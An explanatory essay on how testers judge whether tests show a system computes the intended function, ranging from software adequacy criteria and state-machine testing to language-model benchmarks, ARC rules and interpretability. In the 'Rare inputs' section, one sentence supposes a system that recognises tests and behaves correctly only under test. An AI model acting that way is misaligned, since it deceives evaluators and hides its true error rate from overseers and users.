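Testers need a rule for when to stop, which software engineers call an *adequacy criterion*. *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) gives the example of stopping once the tests have run every statement in the program. An examiner can apply this rule only if she can see the code, and tests that satisfy this kind of rule can still miss simple mistakes. Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, describe a short program that uses height and weight to classify people by body mass index. The program can output "overweight" for an index between 21 and 25, when it should output "normal". Five tests run every path through the code without revealing the mistake, because none has an index in that range.

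In 1983 Elaine Weyuker proposed a criterion based only on inputs and outputs, under which a set of tests is adequate if someone could infer the program from the tests and their results. Such tests, in her words, "cover all aspects of the actual computation performed by the program". The five tests fall far short of this. When Fraser and Walkinshaw gave the results to an algorithm that learns *decision trees*, which classify an input by a series of simple questions, the resulting tree ignored weight.

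Whether an examiner can infer the program depends on her inductive bias as well as on the tests. If a three-bit box computes "at least two bits are 1", the five examples in the first section are an adequate test set for an examiner who infers that function from them. But a box that computes "*b* and *c* are both 1" gives the same five answers, so she would draw the same conclusion about that box and be wrong. If she may pick any consistent function in her hypothesis class, only a specifying set is adequate.

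Weyuker built a prototype that inferred LISP programs, but exact inference is impractical for most software. There is also no general algorithm for deciding whether an inferred program always gives the same outputs as the original.

### Walkinshaw's approximate version

*Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications* (Walkinshaw, 2011) relaxes Weyuker's criterion in the style of PAC learning. The examiner draws two sets of tests at random from the same source. A learning algorithm infers a model of the box from the first set, and the examiner compares the model's predictions with the box's outputs on the second. If the model's error rate on the second set is below ε, the first set is approximately adequate. The method is intended for software without a written specification, so it measures how thoroughly the tests explore the box, not whether the box's outputs are correct.

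Walkinshaw used the PAC formula for finite classes to calculate how many tests would be enough for a box that accepts or rejects strings of up to seven symbols, with three possible symbols. He counted about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷²² candidate machines, which gives about 178,000 tests for ε = δ = 0.1. He calls this unrealistic for such a simple system, but thinks a bound that is too high is better than none.

The bound is useless here because it gives enough tests to try each of the 3,280 such strings 54 times. Part of the excess comes from counting machines that accept the same strings as separate candidates. Counting functions instead gives 2³²⁸⁰ candidates and about 22,800 tests, still seven times the number of strings. The formula was similarly useless for the class of all functions on ten bits.

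Walkinshaw also tried the procedure on a simulated client for SSH, a protocol for securely logging in to another computer. The client rejects any sequence of instructions that the protocol does not allow. After an hour of generating random sequences, he had 42,410 in each set. The model inferred from one set made eight mistakes on the other, an accuracy of 99.98 percent.

However, only eight of those 42,410 sequences were valid. The model rejected three of the eight and accepted five sequences that the client rejected, so it made eight mistakes, the same number as a model that rejected everything. Walkinshaw therefore averaged the model's accuracy on valid sequences, 62.5 percent, with its accuracy on invalid ones, nearly 100 percent. This gave 81 percent, compared with 50 percent for a model that rejected everything.

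### 299 tests without a failure

An examiner who knows the intended function can test the box without a learning algorithm. She draws inputs at random, independently of each other, and compares the box's answers with the right ones. If the box is wrong on at least 1 percent of inputs drawn this way, the chance that it gets *n* of them right in a row is at most 0.99^*n*. This bound is just over 5 percent for 298 tests and 4.95 percent for 299. So after 299 tests without a failure, she can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent.

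This number does not depend on how complicated the box is or how many inputs are possible. A PAC learner needs more examples because its guarantee has to cover every function it might choose after seeing the data, whereas the box's function is fixed before the first test. With a single function in the class, ln |*H*| is 0 and the PAC formula gives 300, one more than the exact calculation, because the formula uses an approximation that is slightly too high.

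| True error rate of the box | Chance that it passes 299 tests | Tests needed for a 95 percent chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1 in 4.6 million | 59 |
| 1 percent | 5 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 22 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 74 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 97 percent | 29,956 |

The 95 percent is not the probability that a box that has passed is good. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 boxes have an error rate of exactly 1 percent and the other 100 make no errors. About 45 of the faulty boxes will pass, along with all 100 perfect ones, so about 31 percent of the boxes that pass are faulty. To work out how likely a particular box is to be good, an examiner needs a prior over boxes as well as the test results.

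The calculation also requires the examiner to choose the number of tests beforehand and to count every failure. If she wants to allow one failure, she needs 473 tests for the same conclusion. If the box fails and its makers repair it, she has to start again with new inputs. Otherwise they could correct only the answers it got wrong and leave the underlying mistake.

### Rare inputs and different inputs

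The test treats all errors alike, so it can easily miss a serious error on a rare input. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease that a diagnostic program always misses. If the program is otherwise perfect, it has a 74 percent chance of passing 299 tests. An examiner worried about that disease should draw 299 patients who have it. She could likewise test an SSH client on 299 valid sequences. Finding that many at the rate in Walkinshaw's sample would take about 1.6 million random sequences, but she can construct them directly if she knows the protocol.

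Passing a test gives no evidence about inputs outside the set the examiner draws from. If she tests addition with both numbers drawn from 0 to 56, a box that computes Kripke's quus will pass every test, because quus differs from addition only when at least one number is larger than 56. If she draws them from 0 to 999, the two functions agree on only 0.3 percent of the pairs, and the box will almost certainly fail the first test. If a system can recognise a test, it can give the right outputs during tests and different ones at other times, so passing any number of tests doesn't limit its error rate in ordinary use.

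In practice, testers rarely draw all their inputs from one fixed source. Fraser and Walkinshaw point out that testers add tests in response to earlier results, include simple sanity checks, and target features that have often failed before. Choosing tests this way can be better for finding mistakes, but it does not support a claim such as "the error rate is below 1 percent".

Unexplored behaviour can also make the tests look better than they are. In another of Fraser and Walkinshaw's examples, 76 tests of the body-mass program covered only the underweight and normal categories. A model learned from them predicted the results well, and the tests scored 0.97 out of 1 for adequacy, although they had run only 40 percent of the program's branches. Tests that ran every branch scored 0.89. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore combine the adequacy score with branch coverage, and in a study of 18 pieces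 of Java code, test sets that scored higher on the combined measure found more faults. An examiner who can't see the code can't use this measure, because branch coverage can't be calculated without it.

### An exact test for finite-state machines

An examiner who can rule out enough functions in advance can be certain of the result. The best-studied case is the finite-state machine, here one that gives an output after every input. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2025) uses a turnstile as an example. It has two inputs, a coin and a push, and starts locked. A coin unlocks it, and further coins have no effect. A push gives the output "free" if the turnstile is unlocked and "locked" otherwise. Suppose it locks again after each person passes through.

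If the examiner can restart the box before each test and knows that it has at most two states, three tests are enough.

| Test | Right outputs for the pushes | What the last push shows |
|---|---|---|
| push, push | locked, locked | a push on a locked turnstile leaves it locked |
| coin, coin, push | free | a second coin leaves it unlocked |
| coin, push, push | free, locked | it locks again after someone passes |

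A push gives "locked" at the start and "free" after a coin, so the coin must have changed the box's state. The box has only two states, so one more push always shows which one it was in. By the end of the tests, the examiner has seen the output and the next state for both inputs in both states. A box that passes is therefore right on input sequences of every length, even though no test had more than three inputs.

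Without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests can show that a box has the right function. If the longest test has *N* inputs, a box could behave correctly for *N* inputs and wrongly afterwards. For example, a turnstile that stays open permanently after its third input would pass all three tests.

Edward Moore and F. C. Hennie showed in the 1950s and 1960s how to test a machine with a known limit on its states. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a more efficient way, now called the W-method. Suppose the box may have up to *k* more states than the intended machine. The examiner uses a known sequence of inputs to bring the box to each intended state. From there she tries every sequence of *k* + 1 inputs and follows each one with inputs that identify the state the box has reached.

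A set of tests is *complete* if every faulty machine within the limit fails at least one of them. For the turnstile with up to *k* extra states, the W-method gives a complete set of 3 × 2^*k* tests, once the examiner drops any test that is just the beginning of another. One extra state requires six tests, ten require 3,072, and twenty require more than three million. With ten possible inputs instead of two, each extra state would multiply the number of tests by about ten.

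Testers can seldom justify a small limit on the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Five such variables can turn one state into 32, so an allowance of twenty extra states is very modest.

### A keypad with a secret code

A faulty machine can have very few states and still be very hard to detect. A keypad that correctly displays each digit someone types needs only one state. A faulty keypad might do the same, except that when someone types 4, 7, 1, 9, 0 and 3 in a row, it displays the last digit wrongly. It needs only six states, to track how much of the sequence it has received.

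Each six-digit code has a corresponding faulty keypad with six states, so a complete set of tests for machines of up to six states must include all 1,000,000 codes. Random testing is even less efficient. An examiner who types 299 random six-digit sequences has a 0.03 percent chance of finding the code, and she would need about three million sequences for a 95 percent chance. Adding one more digit to the code would make the search ten times longer.

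In 1956, Moore described machines like this, which he called combination locks. Knowing the intended function gives the examiner no clue to the code.

### Replacing the limit on states

A tester's *fault domain* is the set of machines she thinks the box might be. It plays the same role as a learner's hypothesis class. Vaandrager and Melse propose a fault domain that limits where the extra states are rather than how many there are. For each state of the intended machine, the tester lists one *access sequence*, a sequence of inputs that leads to that state. She then assumes that every state of the box can be reached by following some access sequence with at most *k* more inputs. This is reasonable if programming mistakes tend to add states close to the intended ones.

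Even a small *k* allows for many extra states. If the intended machine has *n* states and *l* possible inputs, the *n* access sequences have *nl* continuations by one input. Of these, *n* − 1 are access sequences themselves, which leaves *nl* − *n* + 1 possible new states. Each of them can lead to *l* more, and so on for *k* steps, so the box can have up to

*n* + (1 + *l* + … + *l*^(*k*−1))(*nl* − *n* + 1)

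states. One model of the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system has 55 states and 13 inputs. For *k* = 2, the formula gives 55 + 14 × 661 = 9,309 states.

Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method and several related methods cover this much larger domain without additional tests. A set of tests that the W-method produces for FreeBSD machines with up to 57 states therefore also catches every faulty machine in the new domain, including some with 9,309 states. The six tests for a turnstile with one extra state catch faulty turnstiles with up to five states, if every state is within one input of the start or of the state after the first coin.

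Some newer methods use fewer tests by relying on the limit on states, but they lose this advantage. The SPYH-method, for example, needs only five tests for the turnstile with one extra state allowed. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty five-state turnstile that passes all five but fails on coin, push, coin, push, which is one of the W-method's six tests.

The new domain makes each test more valuable, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with *k*. For the FreeBSD model and *k* = 2, the tester has to try all sequences of three inputs from each of 55 states, or about 121,000 combinations. The domain also doesn't help with the keypad. The state just before the last digit of the code is five digits from the start, so *k* has to be 5, and the tester again needs a million tests.

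Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often real faults fall within the domain for a small *k*. They cite an experiment in which Hübner and colleagues planted faults in an airbag controller and a speed-monitoring controller. Test sets from the W-method and a closely related method found significantly more faults than random testing did, even when the faulty machines had more states than the method allowed for. This is encouraging, but Hübner and colleagues did not check how many of those machines the new domain would have covered.

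### Exams written for people

Researchers who test language models have no list of states, and often use tests written for people, such as school exams and mathematics competitions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this is justified. They treat a concept, such as "haiku", as a function that gives 1 for every valid use of the concept and 0 for everything else. An *interpretation* is any function that gives 1 or 0 for each possible use, and one interpretation is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

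A *keystone set* is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation of a concept. In exact identification terms, it is a specifying set for the correct interpretation when the hypothesis class contains only the interpretations people have. A good exam contains such a set for each concept it covers. But if a model can misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, it can answer the whole set correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend, and call each input such a model gets wrong a *potemkin*.

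This can happen with the three-bit functions. Suppose the concept is "at least two bits are 1", and people only misunderstand it by getting the required number of 1s wrong. Then 000, 001, 011 and 111 are a valid exam for people, because they cover every possible count and so expose anyone who is mistaken. A model that computes "*b* and *c* are both 1" also answers all four correctly, so the exam doesn't reveal that the model is wrong on 101 and 110.

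A model's exam score is still good evidence about similar questions. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model that scores 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95 percent on another sample from the same source. But people usually care about other uses of the concept being tested, and the exam is evidence about those only if the model's mistakes resemble a person's.

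### Experiments on definitions and their use

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly.

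| Task | Wrong answers, all models | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 28 percent | 24 percent (DeepSeek-R1) | 33 percent (Qwen2-VL) |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 40 percent | 23 percent (Claude 3.5) | 62 percent (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit a text so that it does or does not fit the concept | 40 percent | 29 percent (Claude 3.5) | 52 percent (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

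Guessing would give 50 percent wrong answers in the first task, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The overall rate they report for this task, after doubling, is 0.55. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it replied that it did not.

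Asking only for a definition may be too easy a test, so the researchers simulated stricter exams that also required correct classifications. A model that passed these was only modestly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly.

Another test checked whether each model's answers were consistent. The model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. The two answers conflicted in 11 percent of cases overall, with rates ranging from 32 percent for GPT-4o to less than 2 percent for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

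In a further experiment, each model wrote five new questions related to each exam question it had answered correctly, then answered the new questions and graded its own answers. Each model also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, to catch models that mark every answer correct. The grades were wrong in 31 percent of cases. For example, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong.

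Mancoridis and colleagues regard 31 percent as a lower limit on misunderstanding, since a model can also mark its own mistakes as correct. The limit holds only if every conflict comes from misunderstanding the concept. Some may come from badly worded questions, careless reasoning, or "wrong" answers that happened to be right.

### What the failures show

The most serious objection is that the experiments did not give people the same tasks as the models. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, points out that students also memorize definitions that they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people, and the gap between defining and using a concept is not peculiar to models. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test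 this. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, and so takes the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly.

The post also criticizes the doubling of the error rates and halves all the figures to undo it. Halving is right for classification and the two tests of self-agreement. But Mancoridis and colleagues report that they did not double the rates for writing and editing, so the error rate there is 40 percent, not 20.

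Some of the tasks measure more than understanding. One asks for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose an action with a stated probability, so a model that understands the concept can still fail through an arithmetic mistake. The psychology examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some answers marked wrong may be reasonable disagreements.

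The conflicting answers also raise a problem for the definition of potemkin understanding, which assumes that a model has a single interpretation of each concept. If a model writes a line as an example of slant rhyme and then classifies it as not being one, it has no single function from lines to 0 or 1. An examiner can restore a single function by counting the whole prompt as the input, but then has to test many wordings of each question. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025 and now have successors, so the error rates are out of date. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates, and applies to any system whose possible misunderstandings differ from a person's.

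A test may also fail to measure the ability it is named after. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 standard tests rank language models. Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often rank the models as similarly as two tests of the same ability do. Rankings on some tests of ethics, bias and privacy match rankings on ability tests more closely than they match each other. These tests may all measure general ability. Alternatively, reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that developers have improved together, so that the same models lead in both. Rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would need models that are strong in one ability and weak in the other, or questions on which such models would give different answers.

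## Evidence beyond correct answers

An examiner who only compares outputs with the right answers can't tell whether a system computes the intended function or a different one until she finds an input on which the two differ. She may find out sooner by asking the system to state its rule, giving it a new task that needs the same concept, or examining the computation inside it.

### ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system infers rules from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles draw on ideas that people acquire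 early, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

Many rules fit the examples in a puzzle, so the solver needs much the same inductive bias as its designer. People seem to share such a bias, even when it misleads them. In Ahn, Do and colleagues' *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), participants solved 80 to 90 percent of 75 ARC puzzles within three attempts, and those who went wrong often gave the same wrong answer.

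AI systems have nearly reached the maximum score on the original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, verified scores of 98 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per puzzle, and 97.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77 percent at its release in February 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

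ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, but the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models' scores.

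### The rule behind a correct grid

These scores count right answers, but a wrong rule can produce a right answer. To find out how often this happens, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models for their rules as well as their grids. The models were OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. The researchers gave them 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and compared the models' rules with rules people had written for an earlier study.

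In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each grid as digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest of these, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fits all the examples and gave the right answer, but it could give a different answer if the colours were numbered differently.

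Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into those that matched the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. The table shows the results for models that could also run Python programs. The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids.

| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that fails on the examples | Unclear or missing |
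|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 3.0 |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

When given the puzzles as text, o3 solved slightly more of them than people did, but about a fifth of its correct grids came with an unintended rule, compared with 3 percent of people's. The percentages for Claude and Gemini when given images are less reliable because each comes from only about 30 correct grids.

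The stated rule also helps predict whether the grid will be right. Based on the reported percentages, o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 of the text puzzles and got 96 percent of those grids right. For about 137 others, it stated an unintended rule that fitted every example, and it got only 55 percent of those grids right. These unintended rules account for more than half of its wrong grids.

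Accuracy overstates how often the models find the intended rule when the puzzles are given as text, but understates it when they are given as images. With images, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 percent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 5.8 percent. The models often misread the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place, so a low score partly reflects poor visual perception.

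A model could produce its grid in one way and describe another, because the stated rule is itself an output. Beger and colleagues found that the rule agreed with the grid in more than 90 percent of cases, but this does not show that the model used the rule to make the grid. Classifying the rules also requires judgement, and pairs of graders agreed on 85 percent of a sample. When a model tried each puzzle three times, its rules fell into the same class all three times for only about 55 percent of puzzles, so one answer is weak evidence of how the model would treat that puzzle again.

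The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the graders could not classify 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share of unintended rules would be 22 percent, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely because many were just unclear or didn't answer the question, but the true difference could be smaller than in the table. Nobody has tested whether people who saw digits instead of colours would also use the digits' values.

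In a small further test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every intended rule unchanged. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23 percent to 17 and 13 percent. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, which would lower its score even if it had found the right rule.

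### A new task that needs the same concept

A concept should be useful for more than the task on which a system learned it. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's method could not address. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

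Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a trained network generalizes from a little new data. In a simple case, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step left, step right or stay. The network first learns to continue sequences of these moves. The researchers want to know whether it keeps track of the walker's position, called the *state*. The probe has four stages.

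1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to each of the five positions.
2. Train a copy of the network on a small set of step sequences, each labelled with the number of the position where it ends.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different assignments and compare the predictions.

"Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A network that tracks the position should make the same prediction for these two sequences under every assignment, and should often make different predictions for sequences that end at different positions. Vafa and colleagues score each property on a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative guess and 1 is perfect. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and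 0.92. Yet both networks always assigned the highest probability to a legal step.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. They also trained copies of the network on simple functions of a system's state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

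They then trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force. Under Newton's law, this is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. To see what law the network's predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple comparison method that was given the true state.

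That comparison favours the simple method. A light planet's orbit around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, just as light and heavy objects fall at the same rate. The force does depend on that mass, so no learner could work out the force from the orbit alone. The researchers added two known forces from each test orbit to the training data, but the simple method also received the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion carries information about both masses. The fitted formula was again wrong, with a force proportional to *m*₁*e*^(−*r*), so missing masses are probably not the whole explanation.

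The results show that the network's force predictions do not follow Newton's law. But symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, including bad predictions that follow no law, so the strange formulas don't show that the network has learned a different law for each sample.

Failure on a new task does not prove that a system lacks the concept, either. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that the values were forces. In their printed example, the value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ where the squared distance from the sun is 728.3. At the last position the squared distance is 656.5, so by Newton's law the value there is 728.3/656.5 times as large, or 3.226 × 10⁻⁵. A single known value is enough to fill in the rest, yet most of the predictions were poor. Newton's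 law appears many times in the training data of all three models, but they may have failed to identify this as a problem where it applied.

Results for the board game Othello are mixed. A transformer trained on 20 million games almost always chose legal moves, but did no better on the probe than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were then trained to report which player had more pieces, the network that had learned Othello was right 96 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Vafa and colleagues found that it tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves, which is enough for choosing a legal move but discards information that other tasks need.

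### Kepler's method or Newton's

Vafa's orbit network may have missed Newton's law because its design favoured other solutions. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed three features of that design. The original network treated each coordinate as 7,000 intervals with unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data which intervals were neighbours, and Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. One change was to use ordinary numbers instead. Another was to add noise to the earlier positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

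The third change had the most interesting effect. If the time step is short, the next position follows approximately from the last two:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

If a body moves from 10 to 13 in one step and its acceleration is −1, its next position is 2 × 13 − 10 − 1 = 15. To predict the next position from only two earlier ones, a network has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. With a hundred positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

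To check which method the networks used, Liu and colleagues looked for weighted sums of the networks' internal values that matched the force or the shape of the ellipse, a technique called a *linear probe*. The table gives the best match's score, where 1 is perfect.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

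The network given a hundred positions made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve reduces the effect of noise. Anyone who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have chosen the Keplerian one. But if, for example, a spacecraft fired its engine halfway through the hundred positions, the last two would still be enough to apply Newton's law, while a single ellipse fitted to all hundred would match neither half of the path. Liu and colleagues did not test this. They argue that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for having the right model of the world, and speculate that only the Newtonian network would work in unfamiliar situations.

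Their result shows that a transformer can represent forces if its design encourages it to. It is weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. By the equation above, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe may find it in any network that stores the last two positions and predicts the next one well. The researchers also simulated only one planet, with a sun of fixed mass, and did not repeat Vafa's test of learning forces from a few examples. They gave the network part of the answer by limiting it to two positions, a number they chose because they knew the form of Newton's law.

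### Describing a function learned from examples

The ConceptARC models could see the examples while they wrote their rules. A harder test is to train a model on input-output pairs, take the pairs away, and ask what function it has learned. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues did this in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They trained it on 19 simple functions, such as *x* + 14 and the remainder when *x* is divided by 2. Each function had a meaningless six-letter name, and each plain training example gave the output for one whole number from −99 to 98.

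The model saw each pair about 13 times, so it could have memorized the outputs. But when the researchers asked it to write a function's definition in Python, it assigned substantial probability to the right definition for most simple functions. Its training had not included this task, and it could not write out any reasoning first. It could also work backwards from an output to the input. It did poorly on functions that combine multiplication and addition.

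To rule out lucky guesses, Treutlein and colleagues measured how often the model gave the same definition when they asked about a different function's name. A model that always wrote one of the 19 definitions would be right by chance about 5 percent of the time. They also trained a model on functions with large constants, such as *x* + 883, which are much rarer in ordinary text, and it still did well. Results were weaker when the model had to combine functions, at 20 percentage points above the baseline for adding or subtracting two functions and 6 points above for applying one to the output of another.

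A correct definition such as "*x* + 14" gives an output for every whole number, including those outside the training range, which a list of right answers cannot do. The examiner can then ask the model for the output at 5,000 and check whether the answer matches the definition it gave.

A model can also learn a function without being able to describe it. In another experiment, each training example came from one of two functions, and neither had a name. The models learned to produce the outputs almost perfectly. They did better than chance at picking the right pair of functions from a list, but still poorly. People often can't describe the rules they follow either. English speakers follow the restriction on "she's" described earlier, but few could state it.

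Later work extended the idea from functions to habits. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, trained models to choose risky options in economic decisions, using examples that never called those options risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many results of this kind, training had roughly the effect of adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values, which pushed all its answers towards a particular concept. In those cases, the model's description and its behaviour have the same cause, so the description is evidence about the behaviour. But the model need not have examined its own behaviour or reasoned from the examples.

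### A network that learned to add

Looking inside a network can show how it computes an answer, which we cannot determine from its outputs and descriptions. The best-known example is a small transformer that learned to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keep the remainder after division by 113 (addition modulo 113), so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

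The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the other pairs. Thousands of rounds of training later, its accuracy on those pairs rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*, and a team at OpenAI had described it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the network's weights. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. Turning the hand by *a* marks and then by *b* marks brings it to the sum, and going past the top subtracts 113 automatically. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of an angle and combines them with formulas such as

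cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*),

where *w* sets how far the hand turns for each mark. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. With a single clock whose hand moves one mark at a time, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998 instead of 1, which is easy to confuse with the right one. The network uses five clocks that turn at different speeds. A wrong answer that is close on one is usually far off on another, so their combined scores separate the right answer clearly.

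The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network. It could no longer add without the components that belonged to the five speeds, but removing the others did no harm. They also found that the clock algorithm had begun to form long before accuracy on new pairs improved, while memorized answers still dominated the outputs. Training penalized large weights, which favoured the clocks because they need smaller ones, and the memorized part eventually faded. During that middle period, someone testing the network on new pairs could have concluded that it had only memorized its sample.

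In this case an examiner could have tested all 12,769 pairs. Internal evidence would be more valuable for a function with too many inputs to test, but large networks are much harder to analyze. The algorithm can also vary between networks that give the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks with a slightly different design learned to do the same addition by averaging the representations of the two numbers instead of multiplying them.

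### Several explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network may not single out one explanation of it. For example, a network can compute exclusive or on two bits by outputting *u* − 2*v*, where its two internal units compute *u* and *v* as follows.

| Input bits | *u*, the sum of the bits | *v*, the sum minus 1, but never below 0 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
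| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a logical explanation, the unit *u* is above zero when at least one bit is 1, *v* is above zero when both are, and the network outputs 1 when *u* is above zero and *v* is not. In an arithmetical explanation, the network adds the bits as binary numbers, *v* is the carried digit, and the output is the last digit of the sum. Both explanations fit every number in the table, but they attribute different concepts to the network.

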